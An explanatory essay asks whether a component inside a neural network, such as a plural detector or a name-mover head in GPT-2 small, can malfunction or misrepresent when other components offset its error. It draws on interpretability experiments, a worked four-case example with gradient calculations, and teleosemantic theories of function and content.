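# Can a Network Component Malfunction When the Whole Network Still Answers Correctly?

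## How a network can answer correctly when one of its parts is wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the parts inside it. Researchers often describe a part by its job, such as detecting plural nouns or copying names from earlier in a sentence. Such a description seems to set a standard for the part. A part that detects plurals should respond to "cats" but not to "lens", and if it responds to "lens", it has made an error. But the network has thousands of parts, and others may offset the error, so that the network still treats "lens" as singular. Has the part then malfunctioned, or has it only done something the description left out?

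*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a common reason for looking inside networks is that many different algorithms can solve the same task, so correct answers don't reveal which one a network used. One possibility is an algorithm with an error in the middle and a correction after it, so correct answers alone can't show whether every part of the network worked properly.

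### What a transformer adds up

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, then scores every token that might come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers' work as repeated addition, in which each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

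The layers are either attention layers or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. An MLP consists of simple units called neurons and transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has twelve attention layers with twelve heads in each. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) count anything that adds its output to the residual stream as a component, whether it is a whole layer, a head or a single neuron. Other researchers study directions in the space of a network's activations (the numbers it computes while it processes an input). These directions can also count as components, since a component is any part that someone can examine and alter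 separately.

After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities. The margin between two tokens is the difference between their logits. It equals the difference between their log probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes, so a margin of 1 means the network gives one token about 2.7 times the probability of the other.

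Since the stream is a sum, a logit is very nearly a sum as well. Suppose that component number i writes the vector Cᵢ, and that w is the direction in the stream that raises the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda treat the final rescaling as linear for any one input, which is an approximation, and obtain

logit ≈ w·C₁ + w·C₂ + w·C₃ + … + b,

where b is a constant for that input. They call each term w·Cᵢ the direct effect of its component. A component can also have indirect effects, through what later components do with its output.

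Errors in a sum can easily cancel. If one term is too high by two and another is too low by two, the total is the same as if both were right. An error that isn't cancelled still won't change the network's answer if it is smaller than the margin by which the correct answer leads. Cancellation may also be part of how a transformer normally works. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons clear old information out of the residual stream by reading it and writing its negative.

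### Mary, John and the name-mover heads

The best-known worked example of how a transformer divides work among its parts concerns sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to ...", where the natural next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues call this the indirect object identification task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and set out to explain how GPT-2 small performs it. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the mean margin between them was 3.56. The 99.3% figure is lenient because it ignores any other word the model may prefer to both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same task and model.

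A network can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together carry out something close to this procedure. Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John" and write the position of the first. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) move this information to the end of the sentence. There, name-mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy whatever they attend to into the output. The signal from the S-inhibition heads turns their attention away from "John". A circuit is a set of components and connections proposed as the explanation of a behaviour. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads are the producers of a signal, and the name-mover heads are its consumers because they use it.

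Wang and colleagues found this division of labour partly by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and running the network again to learn what the component contributes. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it gave them noisy results, and they suspect that later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant background. They therefore used a mean, taken over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. The mean removes the information about which name a head is writing but preserves the fact that it is writing a name. Rushing and Nanda instead substitute the head's output on other, randomly drawn text. With any of these replacements, an ablation shows how the network performs without the component, which can differ a good deal from what the component was doing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and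 colleagues removed the three main name-movers, and a margin of 2.57 fell by only 0.28 because other heads took over.

An interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, replaces a component's state on one input with its state on another. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain it with capital cities. A researcher runs the network on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" but gives one component the state it had in the French run. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the component carries information that the network uses to pick the capital. An advantage over ablation with zero is that the component's new state is one it enters on some input.

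It is easier to show with these interventions that a component matters than to show what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role and note that the same effect can fit several accounts of the role. They advise stating the operation that the component supposedly performs, then deriving from it which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same.

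### Attending to a token and tracking a property

In this field, "attend" refers to numerical weights. At each position, a head assigns the tokens up to that point weights between zero and one that sum to one. In the task with Mary and John, the name-movers give the right name an average weight of 0.59. A statement about weights describes what a head does and can't establish that the head made an error. If a head puts most of its weight on "John", it attends to "John", whatever the right answer is.

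To say that a head tracks a property is to say that its output varies with the property and that later components use this variation. Attention weights alone cannot show this. Elhage and colleagues observe that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what it reads there and how it writes the result. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a token with a large attention weight contributes little if its transformed vector is short, because a head's output is the sum of these vectors, one per token, each multiplied by its weight.

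Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, turn this into a measure. If a head gives a token the weight α, the token's transformed vector is v and the output is o, the contribution of the token is

c = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v).

The middle factor compares the lengths of the two vectors, and the cosine is negative when v points against the output. In heads sampled from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received a large share of the attention but contributed very little. With such tokens left aside, deleting the tokens ranked highest by contribution harmed the predictions of all four tested models more than deleting those ranked highest by attention weight.

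A head can also carry information about something it barely attends to. The S-inhibition heads put about half their attention on the second "John". Their output includes the position of the first "John", which they do not attend to directly and must get from earlier heads. So Wang and colleagues needed separate evidence that the name-movers copy names. They calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

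A component represents a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, only if the network also uses the component's state for something. It is not enough that an observer can recover the property from that state. Millière and Buckner imagine someone who throws block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word, because nothing in the pond uses the ripples for anything.

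### Malfunction, misrepresentation and difference

Calling such a component wrong could mean three things. It may malfunction, or fail to do what it ought to do. A heart that stops pumping malfunctions, but it misrepresents nothing, because a heartbeat doesn't stand for anything. It may misrepresent, or be in a state that stands for something being true when it is false. A smoke alarm set off by shower steam misrepresents the condition of the house, though every part of the alarm may be working properly. Or it may merely differ from what an observer expected. A kitchen clock kept ten minutes fast disagrees with the station clock, but its owner still gets the right time by subtracting ten minutes.

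Misrepresentation involves a state inside the system, which philosophers call the vehicle, and what that state stands for, its content. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both the internal state and the property in the input. For example, "the plural feature" can mean an internal state, which can be active on "lens", or the property of being plural, which "lens" does not have. A misrepresentation is a mismatch between the state and the property, so it is hard to describe when the same word is used for both.

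On a widespread view, representation differs from mere information because it can be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses "information" only for what is true. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses three criteria for representation that Harding set out in 2023. A state represents a property in a task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state could misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the same criteria to patterns of neural activation.

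*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps the requirement that a system use its representations but drops the requirement that they could be wrong. The argument for the second requirement was that representation explains a system's successes and misrepresentation explains its failures. The paper replies that neither explains anything on its own. Errors that the rest of a network offsets raise a further difficulty. If the role of misrepresentation is to explain failures, then a misrepresentation that leads to no failure has nothing to explain, at least as far as the answer is concerned. One can still ask whether the state is false, but the usual reason for asking no longer applies.

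Geiger and colleagues give an example in which misrepresentation is hard to tell from mere difference. The task presents two shapes and two faces, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious procedure is to compare the shapes, compare the faces, and then compare the two results. Suppose this procedure is nearly a causal abstraction of some network. A causal abstraction is a simple causal model that predicts what a more detailed system does, including what it does when someone sets a variable in the model and makes the matching change in the system. On one pair of faces that do not match, the relevant part of the network enters the state it normally has for matching faces, and the network answers wrongly. One natural description is that the part misrepresents the faces. Under a more complicated model, whose variable agrees with the network on every input,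 including this one, the part did what it always does.

The complicated model is more accurate, so calling the state an error means favouring a model that fits the network less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to do so. Simpler models may predict better on new inputs, or the larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and adjust toward the simple procedure. Both reasons are decent, but the second doesn't apply when the network offsets the error, because there is no wrong answer to prompt an adjustment. The case for calling the state an error then rests on the first reason alone.

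A push toward the wrong answer also doesn't show that a component is broken. The circuit for Mary and John contains two heads that attend to a name and lower its score, which reliably reduces the margin. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the network hedge, which would lower its loss on confident mistakes. If so, the heads are useful even when they lower the score of the correct answer, "Mary".

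### Four networks that call "lens" singular

Different computations can produce the same correct answer, as an invented example shows. A network classifies nouns as singular or plural. Its components output numbers, and the network classifies a noun as plural if their total is positive and singular if it is negative. A detector's nominal code is +1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. On "lens", a singular noun that ends like a plural, a detector outputs +1. Four versions of the network still reach a total of −1 and correctly classify the noun as singular.

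Case A is a detector that others outvote. The network has three detectors, which write +1, −1 and −1. The errant one loses.

Case B, like the kitchen clock example, has a constant offset. The network has a single detector, which writes +3 for plurals and +1 for singulars, and its consumer subtracts 2 from that value. So "lens" gives 1 − 2 = −1, and "cats" gives 3 − 2 = +1.

In Case C, the detector follows the nominal code on most words but writes +1 on "lens", an exception that a second unit flags. This unit recognises singular nouns that end in -s, and when it is active, the consumer reverses the sign of the detector's output, so the +1 becomes −1.

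In case D, the network answers correctly by luck. The detector writes +1 where it should write −1, but on the same word a unit that has nothing to do with number writes −2 where it should write 0, so the sum is −1, the correct value.

Someone who sees only the answers, or even the totals, cannot tell the four cases apart on this word. Suppose a researcher notices the detector's +1 and "repairs" the detector by forcing it to write +1 for every plural and −1 for every singular, changing nothing else. The table shows the new totals for "lens" and for an ordinary plural. For the plural, the other detectors in Case A write +1 and the unrelated unit in Case D writes 0.

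| Case | "lens" before repair | "lens" after repair | "cats" after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, outvoted | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| B, constant offset | −1 | −3 | −1 (wrong) |
| C, flagged exception | −1 | +1 (wrong) | +1 |
| D, chance cancellation | −1 | −3 | +1 |

In Cases A and D, the answers stay correct after the repair. In Case C, the repair makes the answer wrong for the word that prompted it, because the consumer still reverses the sign and turns a correct −1 into +1. In Case B, the repair increases the margin for "lens" but makes the answer wrong for "cats", where 1 − 2 = −1. A researcher who tested the repair only on "lens" would have concluded that it worked.

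Ablation separates the cases less well. Setting the detector's output to zero on "lens" gives a total of −2 in Cases A, B and D. In Case C the total is 0, which gives no answer. Case B illustrates Wang and colleagues' worry about using zeros. If singulars and plurals are equally common, the detector's average output is 2, the same amount that its consumer subtracts. When the detector's output is replaced with zero, the consumer still subtracts 2, so the network classifies every noun as singular.

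Correcting the detector's error does not distinguish Case A from Case D, although the network answers correctly for different reasons in each. In Case A, the three detectors usually agree, so two can outvote a single mistake on any word. In Case D, the unrelated unit's −2 is not tied to the detector's error. If the detector also errs on "bus" while the unrelated unit writes its usual 0, the network will call "bus" plural. Even on "lens", correcting only the unrelated unit changes the total to +1. An interchange intervention on an easy word does distinguish the two cases. In Case A, the total on "dog" is −3, and giving the other two detectors the states they have on "cats" changes it to +1 and flips the answer. The same intervention on the unrelated unit in Case D has no effect because that unit writes 0 on both words.

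In Case B, it is hard to see any mistake in how the detector handles "lens". It separates singulars from plurals perfectly, and its +1 looks like an error only to someone who reads it in a code that this network does not use. The detector in Case A is a much more likely candidate for error, because two others with the same code write the opposite on the same word. Case C is open to dispute. The detector alone cannot tell "lens" from a plural, and this can be called a fault that a second unit corrects. The two units can equally be called parts of a single accurate device, with neither in error, and the arithmetic is the same under both descriptions. Even calling the correction a "repair" assumes that the detector ought to follow the nominal code. Philosophers disagree about what could make that true of a component: its training history, its present role in the network, or how people use the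 system.

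## The view that training gives each component a job it can fail at

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but nobody thinks a quiet heart has failed at thumping. One explanation for the difference is that hearts exist today because ancestral hearts kept their owners alive by pumping blood, while the noise did nothing for them. A part's selected function is what it ought to do because earlier parts of its kind survived, or took their present form, by doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* stresses that this is a thin sense of "ought". It allows a biologist to say that a damaged gland malfunctions, but it places no duty on anyone.

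On this view, a component can malfunction even if something else offsets its error and the network answers correctly. Suppose that one of a patient's kidneys fails, the other does the work of both, and a blood test comes back normal. The failed kidney still malfunctions, because its function comes from what kidneys did for the patient's ancestors and doesn't depend on the test result. The view holds that training gives a network's components functions in the same way.

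Teleosemantics is the family of theories that extends this idea to representation. In a simple version, a state represents horses if its job is to carry information about horses, and it misrepresents when it occurs without a horse. Misrepresentation is then one kind of malfunction. An undamaged part can malfunction in this way, as a smoke alarm does when steam sets it off.

### The cow at night

Philosophers turned to functions because theories based on correlation could not explain how a state can be wrong. Suppose that a state represents whatever reliably causes it, and that someone's "horse" state usually occurs when a horse is outside the window. One night a cow causes it. We would normally say that the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But the cow is now among the state's causes, so on the causal theory the state must mean "horse, or cow at night", which makes it correct. The same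 reasoning would make every apparent error correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pressed this objection, called it the disjunction problem, after the "or".

Allowing for imperfect correlations doesn't help. A state that occurs for most horses and a few cows at night correlates better with "horse, or one of those cows" than with "horse", so if the best correlation determines content, the state is never in error. Geiger and colleagues had the same problem with their faces, where a more complicated model fitted every input, so nothing counted as a mistake. Defining content as whatever causes the state in good conditions requires some way to determine which conditions are good. Fred Dretske, who had built a theory of knowledge on information, also faced the problem, because in his sense a state indicates a horse only if there is a horse, and so can't indicate falsely. He therefore proposed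 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error because things sometimes fail to perform their functions.

In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen apply the problem to neural networks. They imagine a network that removes noise from pictures. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network activates its direction for horses and restores the picture as a horse. A researcher looking for a direction that is active exactly when a horse is present will reject this one. The direction may look polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, but perhaps it has a single meaning and the network is sometimes wrong. They suggest that, to find out, a researcher has to ask both what the direction responds to now and what training optimised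 it for.

Wentworth presents this account of function as proof that the problem can be solved, since it at least leaves room for error, but he says he does not necessarily think it is the right solution. Petersen has a different worry. When an image classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, people call this an error because they want it to find cats. It is less obvious that the classifier is wrong by any standard of its own. Similarly, a language model that writes something false may be predicting the next token very well.

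A reader who commented on the dialogue rejects the appeal to history and argues that activating a "horse" neuron for a cow is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, such as confidently expecting a flashlight to reveal a horse. The reader adds that people can mistake a comet for a star even though the difference had no particular bearing on their ancestors' survival. The reader's proposal is attractive for errors that reach the output, but it has an awkward consequence for compensated errors. If a later component offsets the "horse" state and the network correctly predicts a cow, there was no mistake because there was no bad prediction. Under the selection view, whether the component made a mistake is at least open to investigation.

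### Whether gradient descent selects anything

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how its components respond to their inputs. A loss function scores each prediction, with lower scores for better ones. Gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that this is close enough to natural selection for teleosemantics, because weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as useful traits do. Mutations are random, while gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss, but they think this difference doesn't matter because either process establishes a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

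They are probably right about randomness, but gradient descent also differs from natural selection in that it usually revises a single network, rather than working on a population in which some variants do better than others. A detector can therefore persist without any rival being eliminated. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) offers an account that doesn't need rivals. A feature gets a function when feedback on its effects causes it to persist, and its function is to produce those effects. The image classifier AlexNet, for example, develops internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas. Training tends to preserve the weights by which these patterns lead to the answer "panda", because the correlation makes the answer right. Gradient descent fits this account fairly well. It compares each weight with slightly different values, so a weight settles because small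 departures would have raised the loss.

Some things persist because of their effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but leaking is not the hose's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in limiting functions to things that natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised, on the ground that these processes build complex systems that reach their outcomes reliably. This excludes the leak and also some parts of trained networks. A common type of neuron outputs zero whenever its input falls below a threshold. If that happens on every training example, no gradient passes through the neuron, and it persists only because feedback never reaches it. So on the selection view, not every component should count as having a function.

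### What training on text selects for

Even if gradient descent does confer functions, we still have to say which ones. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models have trouble meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history. It concludes that the states a model first acquires, by learning to predict text, represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns the model into a useful assistant, then redirects those states towards what people believe, as expressed in their writing and their ratings of the model's answers. On this account, the states don't come to represent the world itself at either stage.

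Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defended the opposite conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. In a later post about that paper, they set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. It must carry information about the thing, perhaps by a long and indirect route, and training must have kept it because it carries that information. They argue that training on human writing meets the first condition, because people write about the world they live in, so their text links the model to that world indirectly. For the second condition they rely mainly on fine-tuning for factual accuracy, which keeps the states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on how the world is. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that it is the human raters who have this link to the world, and the model has it only through them. The objection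 has some force, because if the raters share a false belief, training will reward a model for repeating it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer another, more tentative argument that doesn't depend on raters. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position on the board, because the position determines which moves are legal. Goldstein and Levinstein describe such a model for Othello. Simple classifiers applied to its internal states identified whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. This is good evidence that predicting sequences can favour states that track whatever generates the sequences. It is weaker evidence about ordinary text, which isn't generated by such tidy rules.

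This dispute affects which standard applies to a compensated error, but a standard still applies. A state that treats Sydney as the capital of Australia may be accurate about what some people believe and wrong about Australia. With grammatical number, what people write and what is correct differ less, since the facts are largely facts about text. Usage and the traditional rule agree on "lens" but not entirely on "data". Writers use both "data is" and "data are", so a plural detector that writes a middling value for "data" has done well if its job is to track usage and badly if its job is to apply the rule.

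A more serious problem for the plural detector is that, even if training confers functions, it may be unclear which function the detector has. Toads have a visual state that helps them catch flies. Many philosophers would say that it represents flies, or food. Karen Neander held that it represents small, dark, moving things, because those are what it evolved to respond to. Likewise, a detector that responds to a final -s is useful in training because most nouns with that ending are plural, so its function could be to mark plurals or to mark the ending. If its function is to mark the ending, its +1 on "lens" is correct, and the disjunction problem returns in a smaller form. Training examples of plurals without a final -s, or singulars with one, could help settle which function it has, but only if they affected the detector.

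### A network with no history

The best-known objection to selected functions is a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by luck produces an exact physical duplicate of a man. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks as the man would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from history, his heart doesn't have the function of pumping and none of his thoughts is about anything. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls this by far the scariest threat to theories of this kind. In a version for networks, a computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained network exactly. The two networks give the same answers and respond identically to every ablation, but if functions come from history, a component can malfunction only in the trained one.

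Some defenders accept this result. Butlin does so for agency, which he also ties to a history of learning. According to the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, David Papineau replies by comparing teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. Imagining a different liquid that behaves exactly like water does not refute a claim about what water is. Shea replies that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire some as he learns from feedback. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) endorse Shea's reply as useful for thinking about AI. It helps Swampman more than the lucky network, though, because a language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so the network could answer questions for years without acquiring functions in this way. The only remaining possibility would be learning within a single conversation, which Coelho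 Mollo and Millière have also suggested might confer functions, according to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024).

Other philosophers define functions by what a system is now disposed to do rather than by its history. Hundertmark argues that they face a dilemma. Timothy Schroeder's theory, for example, requires that whatever produces a representation would change it if it failed to match the facts. A blindfolded person's visual system would not do this, so either the blindfold deprives its states of content, which is absurd, or the theory must say that only normal conditions count. Hundertmark contends that the best account of what makes conditions normal appeals to design or past selection, so the theory depends on history after all. Compensated errors are also a problem for Schroeder's theory. When a network processes a word, a later component may offset a detector's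 wrong output without anything changing that output.

A practical objection probably matters more to interpretability researchers than Swampman does. They often have a network's final weights but no detailed record of its training, and different training histories can produce the same weights. If functions depend on that history, examining the network can't fully establish whether a part has malfunctioned. Many researchers also care more about how a system will perform its present task than about its history, which is why *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes deriving functions from what people use the system for.

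### How hard training pushes against an error that something else offsets

The selection view implies that training holds components to a standard. How far it does so for a compensated error is a matter of calculation. Suppose that a network chooses between two answers and that m is the margin by which the right one leads. The network gives the right answer the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is minus the logarithm of this probability, which comes to

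L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives

dL/dm = −1/(1 + eᵐ).

The minus sign means that a larger margin always lowers the loss. The size of the gradient, 1/(1 + eᵐ), equals the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer. It is 0.5 when the answers are tied, about 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It never reaches zero, so training keeps adjusting a network that already answers correctly. This qualifies what the example from Geiger and colleagues seemed to show. They called a state an error partly because the larger system may adjust towards the simpler procedure, but some adjustment continues throughout training even when the answer is right.

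In all four versions of the plural network, the total on "lens" is −1. If the total is the lead of "plural" over "singular", then "singular", the right answer, leads by 1, and the gradient on the margin has size 0.27. The table shows which way this gradient pushes the detector and whatever offsets the detector's +1, and every push has the same size.

| Case | Push on the detector's +1 | Push on what offsets it |
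|---|---|---|
| A, outvoted | down, towards −1 | the other two detectors go below −1 |
| B, constant offset | down | the consumer subtracts more than 2 |
| C, flagged exception | up, away from −1 | the consumer reverses the sign more strongly |
| D, chance cancellation | down, towards −1 | the unrelated unit goes below −2 |

In Case A, training does push the outvoted detector towards accuracy, but the push weakens as the other two detectors' outputs grow stronger. If those two each wrote −3, the margin would be 5 and the push would be forty times weaker. They also get the same push, although they were already right, because lowering any of the three outputs by the same amount reduces the loss equally.

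Training can apply these pushes to outputs only by changing weights, which many words share. Suppose the errant detector in Case A reads only the last letter, so that a single weight sets its output for both "lens" and "cats". On "cats" all three detectors agree, so the margin is 3 and the detector gets an upward push of 0.05. If plurals in -s occur more than about 5.7 times as often as singulars in -s, the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones, and training makes the error on "lens" worse, at least at first.

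### How the four cases come out

The selection view is clearest about Case B, where it implies that the detector makes no error. The loss depends only on the difference between the detector's output and the amount that the consumer subtracts. Adding the same number to both leaves the loss unchanged on every word, so a detector that writes +3 and +1 with a subtraction of 2 gives the same loss as one that writes +1 and −1 with no subtraction. The loss therefore did not favour the nominal code. (Many training procedures also penalise large weights, which could break the tie, but only in favour of smaller numbers.) Training did favour a gap between singulars and plurals, and the detector preserves that gap on "lens". It still gets a downward push from the loss, so such a push does not prove an error.

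In Case A, the detector misrepresents "lens" if training shaped it to mark plurals, but not if its job is only to mark a final -s. Even if training did shape it to mark plurals, it may no longer have that job, because some versions of the selection view count only recent selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an emu's wings, which no longer have the function of flight although natural selection once favoured the emu's ancestors for flying. Similarly, if the other two detectors became so reliable early in training that this one's output hardly affected the loss, it might have lost its job. Compensation by other components can therefore hide a component's error and, if it lasts long enough, remove the function that made the output an error.

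The verdict on Case D depends on how often "lens" appeared in training. If it never appeared, the cancellation is luck, and a detector whose job is to mark plurals has misrepresented the word. If it appeared often, training pushed the unrelated unit to keep writing a negative number on that word. The effect would have begun by chance but persisted because it helped, which is how functions arise on the selection view. The unit would then have a second job, and the cancellation would no longer be luck. The detector might still be failing at its own job, as the failed kidney is when the other one takes over.

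Case C is the least determinate. Suppose the detector learned to mark plurals before the unit for exceptions formed. If the detector's original job still counts, it fails at that job on "lens". If only recent selection counts, it succeeds, because training has pushed its output on "lens" upwards ever since the other unit formed. If the two units developed together, the detector may never have had the job of marking plurals by itself. A complete record of training would show which history is true, but not how much of the history counts, or whether the job belongs to the detector or to the pair.

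## Whether a signal is wrong when the part that reads it allows for the error

Even a complete record of training would not settle what the detector's +1 means. One part of the network, the producer, makes this signal, and another part, the consumer, uses it. Philosophers who agree that functions determine what a signal means disagree about which part's function matters. The disagreement makes little difference for most signals, but it matters when the consumer allows for the producer's error, which is one way an error can do no harm.

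### The monkey's call and the frog's tongue

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey that hears the leopard call runs into a tree, and one that hears the eagle call looks up. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, argues that these responses fix what the calls mean. On this view, a signal represents the condition that ensures that the behaviour of its consumer, the part that reads the signal, achieves its purpose. Looking up helps a monkey to survive if there is an eagle, so the call means that there is an eagle. It would mean this even if most calls were responses to clouds and aeroplanes. Frequent false alarms may be worth tolerating, because each one only makes the monkey glance up while missing an eagle can be fatal, but only the true calls bring any benefit.

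This consumer-based account also applies inside a single animal. In Papineau's example, the outputs of edge detectors in the visual system represent edges because later mechanisms, which build up representations of whole objects, respond to them in ways that suit edges. The same account applies to components that pass signals to one another inside a network. Ruth Millikan, who made the terms "producer" and "consumer" familiar, has a similar theory, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she rejects the reading in which the producer plays no part in determining content.

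Neander's view of the toad comes from a producer-based account, on which a sensory state represents whatever its producer was selected to respond to. The usual example in this debate is a frog that snaps at passing insects. For Millikan, the frog's signal means there is food. For Papineau, it means there is a flying insect, because catching one is the immediate job of the system that moves the head and tongue. For Neander, it means only that there is something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. So when a frog snaps at a drifting speck of dirt, its signal is false according to Millikan and Papineau but true according to Neander. Her theory still allows for error, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand.

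Papineau thinks Neander is wrong to assume that unhelpful surroundings alone can't make a healthy mechanism misrepresent. Neander argues in her defence that scientists explain vision by starting from the surface features an animal detects, so they need the contents her theory assigns. Interpretability researchers have reasons to want both kinds of content. They need to know what a detector responds to in order to predict when it will be active, and how later parts use its output in order to predict what happens next.

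### Reading a clock that is always fast

At 8:00 a kitchen clock shows 8:10, and its owner, who knows it is fast, subtracts ten minutes. On a consumer-based account, the hands mean 8:00 to the owner, because the owner's response to them succeeds if it is 8:00. On a producer-based account, they mean 8:10 and are wrong, because the maker built the clock to show 8:10 at 8:10. A guest who doesn't know the clock is fast will leave ten minutes early, so for the guest the clock is wrong even on a consumer-based account.

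Case B resembles the clock, but it contains no error on either account, because training shaped the detector and its consumer together. The accounts differ only if the two parts have different histories. Suppose the detector first learned the nominal code, an engineer then accidentally raised all its outputs by 2, and further training changed only the consumer, which learned to subtract 2. The resulting network is identical to Case B. On a producer-based account, the detector's job is still to write −1 for singulars, so its +1 on "lens" is a mistake that the consumer corrects. On a consumer-based account, +1 came to mean "singular" once training had adapted the consumer to it.

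In Case C, assume that the detector writes +1 for every singular noun in -s, so that the second unit flags every exception. The consumer treats +1 as plural without the flag and as singular with it, and both treatments succeed. When several beliefs guide an action together, Papineau's method is to find the condition under which the whole set leads to success, then compare different sets to see what each belief contributes. Here the comparison has two solutions. In one, +1 means "plural" and the flag means "the detector is wrong about this word", so the detector has misrepresented "lens". In the other, +1 means "plural, or singular with a final -s" and the flag means "singular with a final -s", so the detector is right. Both fit every combination that occurs in training. They differ only about −1 with the flag, and because that combination never occurs, training never favoured either way of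 treating it.

If the detector in Case C reads only the last letter, it responds to a final -s, but on Neander's theory it may still represent plurality. Her theory says that if selection favoured a response to light as a means of responding to the object that reflects it, the state represents the object. This explains why we see chairs and not the light they reflect. A final -s may be related to plurality as the light is to the chair, since writers add the -s because they mean more than one thing, whereas being nutritious doesn't make an insect small and dark. If training favoured the response to -s as a means of responding to plurals, the detector represents plurality and is wrong about "lens". A producer-based account can therefore imply an error where a consumer-based account leaves the matter open.

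Cases A and D are easier. In both, the consumer counts the detector's +1 on "lens" towards "plural" as usual, and other contributions outweigh it. Case D is like Papineau's example of a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, unaware that it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water by luck, and its belief about the stream was still false. In Case A the right answer isn't luck, but the detector that erred didn't contribute to it. This suggests that a regular correction changes what a signal means if the consumer has learned to read the signal differently, but corrects a mistake if other signals merely outweigh it.

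The rule is harder to apply in a transformer because the residual stream adds contributions together before later parts read them. Subtracting 2 in the consumer has the same effect as having another unit always add −2. If a later part reads only the sum, the signal may be the sum, which is right on "lens" in Cases A, B and D. The detector's own output has a consumer only if the detector writes in a direction that some later part can read separately.

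### Signals that are always wrong in the same way

Perhaps a signal could be false every time and still serve its purpose perfectly, if the consumer always allows for the error. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that a theory of representation should permit this. She starts from the statistical distinction between a reliable test, which gives much the same result each time, and a valid test, which measures what it is meant to measure. The SAT, an American college admissions test, may be reliable even if it is bad at predicting success in college. Perception could be reliable without being accurate in the same way. If nothing is really coloured, seeing your car as red is always a mistake, but it still helps you find the car in a car park.

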